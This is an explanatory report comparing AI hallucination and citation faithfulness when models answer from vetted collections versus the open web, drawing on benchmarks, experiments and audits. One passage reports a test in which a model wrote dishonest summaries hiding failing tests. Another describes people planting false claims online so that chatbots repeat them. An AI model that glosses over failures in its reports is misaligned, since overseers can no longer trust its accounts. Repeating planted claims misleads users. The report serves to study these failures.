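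FACTS Grounding can therefore no longer measure how far the best models are from perfect. It can still distinguish them from weaker models, because false alarms at this rate could not explain o3's 36%.

The human ratings are better evidence about the strong form of the claim. Raters rejected 68 of the 320 responses (21%), even though every model had a document that could answer the request and was told to use nothing else. Those models are now old, and the raters will have made some mistakes, but it is hard to believe they were wrong about all 68.

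A change of judges can also be mistaken for a change in the models. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, presumably under the original three judges. Under the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same prompts. Most of the 14-point drop probably comes from stricter judging, so comparing an old score with a new one could hide a real improvement or show a decline that didn't happen.

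The test is easier than real use in one respect, because the contractors' instructions excluded requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, or that ask about an author's tone or intent. People who consult a government chatbot often need some reasoning, for instance about whether an income rule applies to someone who started work halfway through the year. A model that can find and restate the rule may still apply it wrongly.

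### The labs' own figures in 2026

Several generations of leading models have come out since those scores, and their makers report large improvements, though on different tests. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the company changed these to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then changed them back. To explain the changes, OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and test set-up.

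Astra does better than Sol in both versions, so the improvement may well be real. But noise of a few points is as large as Astra's 4.2% error rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical report on the model, gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without such details, 4.2% is not a usable estimate of how often Astra would misreport a trusted document.

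In a test closer to the question, Anthropic gave its models a coding session in which tests fail and features remain unfinished, and asked for a summary. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that analysed Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The record of the session was accurate, so a summary that hid the failures was a synthesis error. Every case contained bad news that a model might gloss over, so the rates for ordinary documents could be quite different. Still, a fall from 65% to about 4% is too large to dismiss as noise, and suggests that training can greatly reduce some kinds of unfaithfulness.

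Another of Anthropic's tests covers missing documents. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a page of charts on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes "input hallucinations", in which the model misrepresents its input, for example by inventing the content of something missing. A service with a vetted collection runs this risk whenever a file fails to load or a search returns nothing. The quality of the collection makes no difference then, because the model hasn't seen any of it.

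### A reporter's questions to 300 documents

Both leaderboards give the model one text and a clear task, but a journalist is more likely to have many documents and a vague question. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this situation in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, using what was in effect a small vetted collection of 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They gathered 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers from the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the databases ProQuest and Westlaw.

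The researchers wrote five queries, ranging from a request for the main arguments for a ban to one for point-by-point information from particular court cases. They put each query to three tools in July and August 2025, with 10, 100 or all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so they tested it only with 10 and 100. One of the researchers then checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence.

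| Tool | How it used the documents | Responses | With a hallucination | Average number in each faulty response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with GPT-5 | Retrieved from uploaded files | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Read every document in the prompt | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | Retrieved passages and cited them | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

(The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the percentages are the same either way.)

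All three tools worked from the same collection, so document quality can't explain why NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about a user's own files, had a third of the others' error rate. Hagar and colleagues credit its combination of retrieval and explicit citations. They point to the most specific query, which depended on two documents included in every sample. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on it regardless of how many documents they had, while NotebookLM handled it more reliably.

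Their explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the tools also differ in their underlying models and hidden settings. The sample is small, and if all three tools were equally good, NotebookLM would still produce two or fewer of the 12 faulty responses about 7% of the time by chance. The study is better evidence that errors occur with sound documents than that any particular tool avoids them.

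The tools described documents in ways the text did not support, such as claiming that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a court filing was meant for legal practitioners. They also dropped attributions, so that a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, was stated as fact. Most errors did not involve invented names or numbers. The researchers call this problem "interpretive overconfidence" and found it in all three tools.

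Readers and automatic detectors could easily miss a lost attribution. The senator's claim appears in the collection in nearly the same words, so a detector that rewards overlapping words would probably pass it. But without the attribution, the claim seems to be backed by the newspaper or court database, when the document shows only that a politician made it. A vetted collection may even make this error more harmful, because readers have more reason to trust answers drawn from it.

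Some errors were more blatant, and several hallucinations contained fabricated quotations. This seems to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that fabrication isn't the problem. They rated half of the hallucinations moderate, meaning false but plausible, and another 14% alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited.

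### What a low rate means for a busy service

Models now make far fewer errors than the summarisers of 2020, at least on short, simple texts. On FACTS Grounding, where the newer results share the same prompts and judges, OpenAI's score rose from 45.6% with GPT-4.1 to 76.17% with GPT-5.2, despite a dip in between. The evidence that errors persist is strongest for long or technical documents, and for broad questions over many documents where the answer has to keep track of who said what. Both are common in work with legal databases, medical reference works and newspaper archives. But Hagar and colleagues' figures are from the summer of 2025, and today's models would probably do better on the same queries.

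Even a low error rate produces many faulty summaries. A news service that publishes 10,000 summaries a day would publish 330 faulty ones at Vectara's best rate of 3.3%, and 1,360 at Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%. At 3.3%, someone who read 20 summaries a day would have about an even chance of seeing at least one faulty one each day. If a better model cut the rate to 0.5%, the service would still publish 50 a day, and although most might be trivial, nobody would know in advance which were serious.

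The service could screen its summaries before publishing them. If 3% contained an error, the detector from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would flag 755 summaries a day and miss 30 faulty ones. If an editor needed three minutes to compare each flagged summary with its source, the checking would take about 38 hours a day, a full day's work for five people. This would cut the number of faulty summaries from 300 to 30 a day if the editors caught every error in the flagged summaries.

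## Experiments that change only the source collection

To find out whether a vetted collection will serve an institution better than the open web, researchers have to keep the model and the questions the same and change only where the documents come from. Tests with supplied documents don't make this comparison, and few researchers have tried it. Two experiments come close, one in Japan on cancer and one in Iceland on the European Union, and several medical studies make narrower comparisons. In both of the main experiments, the model gave fewer wrong answers with the vetted collection, mostly because it declined more questions.

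### Cancer questions in Japan

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built six chatbots from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each model answered from the public information site of Japan's National Cancer Center, from Google results, or from its training alone. Medical professionals write and review the Cancer Center's site.

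In 2024, the researchers asked each chatbot 62 questions, 31 of which the site covered. The other 31 were on topics that people raise on Yahoo's question-and-answer forum, and the researchers confirmed that the site had nothing on them. They prompted the model to answer from the supplied text and to say so if it didn't know.

The published hallucination rates are percentages of all questions asked, including those the chatbot declined to answer. The rates in the table are percentages of only the questions the chatbot answered. The table combines results from the two models, so each group of 31 questions produces 62 attempts.

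| Source | Covered questions answered, of 62 | With a hallucination | Uncovered questions answered, of 62 | With a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Center site | 52 | 2 (4%) | 0 | none |
| Google results | 42 | 5 (12%) | 38 | 17 (45%) |
| No retrieval | 62 | 27 (44%) | 62 | 21 (34%) |

The chatbots that used the Cancer Center's site gave 2 faulty answers, and those that used Google gave 22. Of the 20 extra faulty answers, 17 were on questions the site didn't cover, which the chatbots using the site didn't answer. Not answering therefore accounts for 85% of the difference.

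It is unclear whether the vetted site also made the answers more accurate. Nishisako and colleagues estimate that the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with Google, but that estimate combines covered and uncovered questions. For covered questions only, the raw counts give odds about 3.4 times as high. If the two sources were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

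Retrieval of either kind made a much clearer difference on the covered questions, where the hallucination rate fell from 44% without retrieval to 12% with Google. When chatbots using Google's results answered the uncovered questions, they hallucinated at least as often as the models without retrieval.

GPT-4 made no errors with the vetted site, but it gave only 22 answers, too few to show that vetting stops a system from making things up. A true error rate as high as 13% could still produce that many answers without an error. GPT-4 also declined nine questions that the site covered. The researchers suspect faults in the search or in how they stored the pages. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 used the same database and answered 30 of the 31 covered questions. Either GPT-4 was too cautious, or GPT-3.5, which made both of the errors, filled some gaps from memory.

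The study can't show how many of the errors were synthesis errors, because its definition of hallucination also covers source errors. The definition includes invented hospitals and wrong facts, but also confident statements that lack medical evidence, which made up about a third of the total. Asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google chatbots named turkey tail. If a retrieved page recommended it, they were faithfully repeating a bad source. But GPT-4 gave the same answer without retrieval, so the claim could also have come from training. The researchers think that misinformation in the search results caused many of the errors, but they did not check the pages.

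One researcher classified the answers and consulted a second on doubtful cases. The chatbots differed in search method as well as source collection, since Google ranked the web pages and a separate database searched the Cancer Center's site.

### An Icelandic archive and the open web

Einarsson and colleagues used a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for most answers. The same model wrote the 287 questions from material on the public debate before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening talks to join the EU. The system answered each question twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles in the service's archive and once from web searches that the model ran itself.

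Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they thought unfit. They could see whether an answer came from the archive or the web, because they had to see the sources to judge them.

| Share of reviews or answers | Archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
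| Cited at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all answers | 71% | 81% |
| Factually accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The figures for flagged sources can't be compared directly, because the reviewers could flag an archive article only for being out of date and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, the students objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports where the original was available.

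Web search looks more accurate across all the answers, mainly because the archive system often refused to answer, and a refusal tends to fail several criteria at once, including accuracy. The archive system refused often because its articles, from 2011 to 2013, contained little about many current questions. Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% carried a disclaimer that the material was insufficient.

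When only answers that addressed the question are compared, the two systems no longer differ significantly on accuracy or freedom from hallucination. This doesn't establish that they are equally accurate. The archive system scored four points higher on accuracy, but with 159 reviews for the archive and 204 for the web, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points in the web's favor to about 11 in the archive's. The two groups also cover different questions, since the archive system mostly answered those that its articles suited. The archive system did score significantly higher on publishability, by 15 points.

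The remaining 11% of archive answers were inaccurate even though experts had written and approved every article. Some of these errors probably came from outdated articles, because a statement that was correct in 2012 can be false in 2026, but the scoring did not separate them from mistakes made in writing the answers. The hallucination scores are also unreliable. When more than one student reviewed an answer, they agreed on whether it contained a hallucination only 74% of the time, even though they judged the great majority of answers to be free of hallucinations. A small difference between the systems could easily go unnoticed.

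The systems differed in their prompts as well as their documents. Only the archive prompt included an instruction to say so if the articles did not contain enough information. This instruction may explain some of the archive system's refusals, although a model that can search the whole web will also have less need to refuse.

Among the web answers, those with weak sources were not clearly more likely to contain hallucinations. The students judged 84% of answers with a flagged source free of hallucinations, compared with 92% of the others, but the difference was not significant. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which analyses the citations of search-connected models, also concludes that choosing suitable sources and reporting them faithfully are separate engineering problems. An institution could therefore improve its sources without making its answers more faithful to them.

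### When the collection contains the answer

Both experiments included many questions that the vetted collection could not answer. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* by taking their 130 questions from neurology guidelines on the permitted sites. They put each question to three models from Perplexity, an AI search company, four times with the open web and four times with the search limited to the sites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two physicians rated each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced it.

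| Model | Correct with the open web | Correct with neurology sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

This is the best evidence that vetting can improve the answers themselves, because the result doesn't depend on excluding refusals. The weakest model gained 18 points and the stronger ones about 8. For Sonar, citing even one blog, news site or general health portal halved the odds of a better rating, while for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro the type of source made no significant difference. Stronger models may be better at ignoring poor pages.

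For the two stronger models, though, the share of answers rated wrong hardly changed. Their gains came from answers that moved from "inaccurate", which included incomplete answers, to "correct". The filter seems to have made good answers fuller and more precise but done little to reduce the worst ones.

Even the best combination left 11% of answers less than fully correct, although it could search the sites containing the guidelines behind every question. Masanneck and colleagues did not establish how many of these failures came from the search and how many from the writing. An institution that had already vetted its documents would still have these failures in either case. A closed, certified medical chatbot did no better, answering just over 75% of the same questions correctly, according to *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*.

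The filter excluded unreliable pages and also directed the search to the sites that held the answers. An institution's vetted collection will rarely match its users' questions so well, so it matters which of these effects produced the gain.

An experiment with different medical collections suggests that having the right documents was more important. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) gave GPT-3.5 passages from medical literature, Wikipedia, both together, or the web, and measured the percentage of multiple-choice questions it got right.

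| Collection | PubMedQA (research questions) | MedQA (medical exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical literature | 68.5 | 67.0 |
| Medical literature and Wikipedia | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Web search | 60.2 | 66.3 |
| Wikipedia | 57.4 | 63.6 |
| No retrieval | 36.7 | 61.5 |

The medical collection beat the web by 8 points on questions about research findings, but by less than a point on exam questions, whose answers are easier to find elsewhere. Adding Wikipedia to the medical literature didn't change the scores, though it should have lowered them if the benefit had come from keeping general sources out. But Wikipedia is fairly reliable, so scores might still fall if the added sources contained deliberate falsehoods.

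Authority doesn't make up for poor relevance, either. *MedFact* (2025) tests whether models can find errors in Chinese medical texts. DeepSeek-R1 caught 76% of the errors without retrieval, 71% with authoritative journals and clinical guidelines that were not closely relevant, and 77% with closely relevant references. Authoritative documents on a related subject may lead a model to accept an error as correct, or may distract it.

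Comparisons between a vetted document and no document give larger effects. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* used questions from a German guideline on oral and facial surgery, and found that supplying the guideline cut hallucinations from 42% to 4%. As in neurology, weaker models gained most in accuracy. The comparison does not show whether the web would have worked nearly as well. An automatic judge produced the figures, and a false-alarm rate of a few per cent could account for all of the remaining 4%.

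### The trade-off between coverage and trust

The table uses the two main experiments to compare the errors that a vetted system avoids by declining questions with the correct answers that it withholds. It shows roughly what a user would get from 100 questions. A faulty answer is one with a hallucination in the Japanese rows, and one that the students judged factually inaccurate in the Icelandic rows.

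| System | Sound answers | Faulty answers | No answer to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Cancer Center site | 40 | 2 | 58 |
| Japan, Google results | 47 | 18 | 35 |
| Iceland, archive | 43 | 5 | 52 |
| Iceland, web search | 78 | 14 | 8 |

Opening the system to the web produced about 35 more sound answers and about 8 more faulty ones in Iceland, but only 6 or 7 more sound answers and 16 more faulty ones in Japan. Suppose a refusal does neither good nor harm, and a faulty answer does *k* times as much harm as a sound answer does good. The web is then the better choice in Iceland if *k* is below about 4, but in Japan only if *k* is below about 0.4. Hardly anyone would accept such a low value of *k* for cancer advice.

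The results differ partly because the Japanese test used older models and a subject on which, as Nishisako and colleagues note, earlier research had found a great deal of harmful material on Japanese websites. The researchers also deliberately chose questions so that the sources didn't cover half of them, so the 58% without an answer reflects that choice rather than what patients would normally ask. An institution would need to calculate these figures from its own users' questions.

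A refusal can also cause harm. Someone who gets no answer from a cancer service may ask a general chatbot instead, and in the Japanese experiment the models without retrieval hallucinated in about 39% of their answers. Vetting protects people from the institution's own errors, but it may not protect those who go elsewhere.

A closed collection also reduces errors this way only if the model declines to answer when the collection lacks the information. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients preparing for a medical procedure asked ChatGPT questions, some of which went to a version that drew on a closed document of frequently asked questions. With the document, 5 of 52 answers contained hallucinations, compared with 15 of 39 without it. In four of the five cases, the document had no information on the question, but the model answered anyway. Laboratory experiments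 show that models vary widely in how readily they decline.

Published error rates depend heavily on how researchers count refusals. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China false claims, compared with 24% for Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to respond on sensitive topics, and the audit counted refusals as failures. Nishisako and colleagues counted refusals as free of hallucination. Under NewsGuard's rule, the Cancer Center chatbots would have failed on more than half of questions.

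### Asking a model to prefer trusted sites

A builder who wants both the web's coverage and a vetted collection's reliability might ask the model to prefer a list of trusted sites. The Icelandic web prompt listed dozens of official, academic and news sites for the model to choose over blogs, opinion columns and unfamiliar outlets. More than a third of the answers still cited a source that a reviewer flagged.

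To measure the list's effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran all 287 questions again with and without it in the prompt. The share of citations that went to listed sites rose from 12% without the list to 21% with it, so about four in five still went elsewhere. These figures measure how far the model complied with the list, not how reliable its sources were, because no one reviewed the sources in this test and a citation outside the list isn't necessarily a bad one.

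Writing a good source list is also hard. This one included an Irish fishing magazine among its reputable news outlets but left out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The system never cited RÚV in the answers the students reviewed, but in the rerun it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The only known differences between the original run and the rerun were a few days and the required citation format. If such small changes can alter the mix of sources this much, a single check before launch is a poor guide to what the system will cite later.

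In the neurology study, Perplexity's filter removed other sites from the search, so they never reached the model. Unlike a prompt, a filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions, though no study has compared the two on the same system. Even with a filter, the model can still draw on its training.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to decide which sources to allow. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of giving a public body that power, because it also amounts to deciding what citizens may read. Listing whole sites is also imprecise. Vísir, a popular Icelandic portal, was flagged eight times, and every flag for untrustworthiness concerned an opinion piece by a member of the public, which the site keeps separate from its news. A list of sites would have had to either exclude Vísir's journalism or admit the opinion pieces.

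One compromise is to choose the permitted sites separately for each question. Masanneck and colleagues propose using a small program to identify the question's medical field and set the filter to match before a larger model writes the answer. Einarsson and colleagues suggest a simpler change for Iceland, adding the service's own archive to the sources recommended to the web system. They had deliberately left it off that list for the experiment, and reviewers noticed several web answers that used a weaker source when a better archive article existed.

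Even without restrictions, search-connected models do some selecting among sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the sites they cite tend to rank higher on Tranco, a popularity ranking, than their search results do overall. However, in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), which covers almost 56,000 questions, AI search engines returned less popular sites on average than ordinary search engines did, and 37% of the sites they used did not appear in the ordinary results. Popularity is only a rough guide to reliability, so neither study shows how often the sources were wrong.

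### Planted claims and propaganda

Vetting is most clearly useful against people who publish false claims so that AI systems will repeat them. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, wrote an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He described the stunt, including the South Dakota contest he cited as evidence, to Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, both ChatGPT and Gemini then credited him with this skill, and the trick took only about 20 minutes.

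The subject was easy to exploit because nobody else had written about it. A system restricted to an established newspaper's archive would have found nothing on the subject and, if working properly, would have reported that.

A Swedish team tried something similar with an invented disease, "bixonimania". Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes how, in early 2024, the team published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, which doesn't require peer review. The papers contained obvious jokes, including references to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*. Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity still treated the disease as real, according to Futurism, and ChatGPT called it probably made up but said it was real a few days later.

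Governments and their supporters do this on a larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's arguments about a third of the time. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 but none in August 2025, because they could now search the live web. They could find material there on every topic, including topics where much of it was propaganda.

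More recent results are better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots with web access and four search engines on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. In mid-July 2026, they asked each system two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

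The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots did not challenge the false story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the relevant links on the search engines' first page offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The chatbots' remaining answers, a little under a fifth, were muddled, for instance because they repeated the story first and added doubts much later. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Bing's failed most of the time.

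Open-web chatbots therefore repeat false claims much less often than the earlier figures suggest, but they are still far from safe. The 7% is not comparable with the earlier third because the questions and scoring differ. If the muddled answers also count as failures, the rate is about 25%, close to the 24% for Western chatbots in NewsGuard's August audit. The test was small and in English only, and Google objected that such questions are rare. NewsGuard also benefits from concern about the open web, because it sells reliability ratings and runs a chatbot restricted to publishers it approves, though NPR analysed the answers itself.

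NPR checked the gist of each answer rather than every sentence, so the test mostly measures source errors. A source error can look like a fabrication. For example, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine, so a collection built from *Le Point*'s real archive would not have contained it.

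Failures are more common where reliable coverage is thin. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that none had addressed, as Abu-Fadel reports. A vetted collection will often have nothing on these unchecked stories either. The system can then decline to answer, which is an advantage over an open-web system that might find only the false version.

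Vetted collections can also contain planted claims. A peer-reviewed paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited the fake preprints about bixonimania, a disease that doesn't exist, and the journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* made inquiries, according to the newsletter aicentral. Until then, a medical system restricted to peer-reviewed journals could have retrieved the paper and faithfully reported the disease as real.

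## Studies of whether citations support the claims

An answer that cited the *Cureus* paper on bixonimania would have accurately cited a false source. An institution that has vetted its pages has more reason to worry about the opposite case, where the page is sound but doesn't support the answer. Since 2023, researchers have been checking cited pages to see how often this happens.

### Attribution, precision and recall

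Much of this work builds on a definition that Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021. As Wu, Wu and colleagues explain in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), a text is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if a human reviewer would agree that it is true given those sources. The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the sources are right, so the definition is close to faithfulness. For a whole answer,

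AIS score = attributable sentences ÷ all sentences.

Inline citations make a more specific promise, that a particular page supports a particular sentence. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues, tests this with two measures, as does an audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang from the same year:

citation recall = sentences that their own citations fully support ÷ all sentences

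citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations.

If a sentence needs two pages to support it, both citations count as good. ALCE uses an entailment model to judge citations, while Liu, Zhang and Liang used people.

Suppose that the clinic's chatbot answers a question about the vaccine in four sentences, drawing on the clinic's leaflet and its travel page:

| Sentence | Cites | What the pages say | Do its citations fully support it? |
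|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine requires two doses. | Leaflet | The leaflet says two doses. | Yes |
| The second dose follows after four weeks, or two for travellers. | Leaflet, travel page | The leaflet gives the four weeks and the travel page the two. | Yes |
| It is safe in pregnancy. | Travel page | Pregnant travellers should ask a doctor. | No |
| Side effects are usually mild. | Nothing | The leaflet says this. | No |

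The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations are good, so precision is 75%. The AIS score is also 75% if the reviewer can check every sentence against both pages, because the leaflet describes the side effects as mild, even though the chatbot didn't cite it for that claim. A system can raise its precision by citing less. If the chatbot's only citation had been the leaflet for the first sentence, its precision would be 100% and its recall 25%.

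The sentence about pregnancy is the dangerous one, and its link leads to a page that the clinic wrote and approved. (Researchers who test legal tools call such a citation "misgrounded".)

Liu, Zhang and Liang's reviewers checked answers from four early AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, precision was 74.5% and recall was 51.5%, close to the figures in the example. *Verified Misguidance* also cites the recall figure. Those products have since closed or changed a great deal, so the numbers are mainly useful as a baseline.

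### Medical answers with reputable links

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. The pipeline splits each answer into statements and checks each one against every page the answer cites. A statement passes if any of those pages supports it, even one that the model cited for something else, so the test is more lenient than citation recall. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one.

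The 2024 preprint covers older models and 1,200 questions. In it, GPT-4 with web search most often cited the Mayo Clinic, the US National Institutes of Health and the Cleveland Clinic. Its links worked 99% of the time, and 96% of the working ones supported at least one of its statements. The pages were therefore mostly reputable and nearly always relevant, but 31% of its statements had no support in them. Doctors reviewed 110 of the pairs that the automatic judge had rejected and agreed with it on 105, so wrong rejections can't explain much of the 31%.

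Missing citations explain more of the unsupported statements. GPT-4 gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, although the prompt asked for them, so the statements in those answers had no support. If the share was exactly 20% and those answers were of ordinary length, sources supported about 87% of the statements in the remaining answers, and every statement in about 68% of those answers. This is better than the headline figure suggests, but about a third of the answers with sources still contained at least one claim that none of the sources backed.

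The kind of question also affected how often answers were fully supported. Wu and colleagues generated a third of the questions from Mayo Clinic pages and another third from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to almost 80% of the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of the Reddit ones. The researchers point out that a single source often contains the answer to a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are more open-ended. An institution that tests its chatbot on questions written from its own pages will therefore probably overestimate how well the chatbot's answers to users are supported, since users' questions are likely to resemble the Reddit ones more closely.

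### News excerpts and licensing deals

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) reports a simpler test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and link. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

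The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Over its 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and it never declined to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

Some of the publishers had licensing deals with OpenAI or Perplexity. Such deals typically give the AI company direct access to the publisher's articles, so one might expect better citations. The results were uneven:

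- *Time* had deals with both companies and was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately, though neither company's tools got all ten excerpts right.
- The *San Francisco Chronicle* was part of a deal between OpenAI and its owner, Hearst. ChatGPT identified one of its ten excerpts and gave no link.
- The *Texas Tribune* was a partner of Perplexity, but for three of its ten excerpts Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites.

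The test used ten excerpts per publisher and tried each one once, so it can't rule out that deals help somewhat. The deals didn't guarantee a correct citation, and *Time*'s chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told the researchers that the AI companies had not committed to complete accuracy.

The Tow Center's test measures whether a tool can trace a text to its origin, not whether a page supports a claim. A chatbot could summarise an article accurately and still link to the wrong copy of it. Audits of news assistants therefore score sourcing separately from accuracy.

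### Better links in 2026, but not clearly better support

Broken links have since become much rarer. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models research questions on the open web and write reports with citations. Their software fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of citations.

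| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A closed collection with a good search could bring the figures in the first two columns close to 100%. The figure in the last column depends on what the model writes, and for GPT-5.4 it is 46 points lower than the figure in the second.

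When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pages both models cited stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but a model that reads more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

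The scoring was also strict. A citation at the end of a passage counted as covering the uncited sentences before it, so a model could lose points for sentences the citation wasn't meant to support. The judge rejected any claim it was uncertain about, and the researchers calibrated it on only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The support figures are therefore probably too low, although strict scoring can't easily explain why one model scored twice as high as another under the same rules.

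*Verified Misguidance* covers 761,495 citations from ten models' answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A judge model rated whether the answer accurately reflected each cited source and whether the source was of a suitable type for the subject. The answers misrepresented the source in 30.6% of cases, and 27.1% of the sources were unsuitable.

The models that chose the most suitable sources did not report them the most accurately. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable source only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, cited unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time and misrepresented its sources 12.3% of the time. A filter that blocked every unsuitable source would have removed only 8% of GPT-5's citations. Even if GPT-5 had misrepresented all of those, about four-fifths of its misrepresented citations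 would have remained.

The paper also reports the share of citations that failed on each measure alone and the share that failed on all of them, including a third measure of whether the source's purpose suited the question. From these shares, we can calculate that the models misrepresented about 33% of the suitable sources and 24% of the unsuitable ones. If bad sources were the main cause of unfaithful answers, the models would have misrepresented unsuitable sources more often than suitable ones.

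Part of the gap arises because the models that report faithfully happen to use search systems that return more blogs. Official documents and research papers may also be longer and harder to check, so the judge could have missed supporting passages. The result therefore doesn't show that good sources cause distortion, but it does make it unlikely that vetting alone would have removed most of the misrepresentation.

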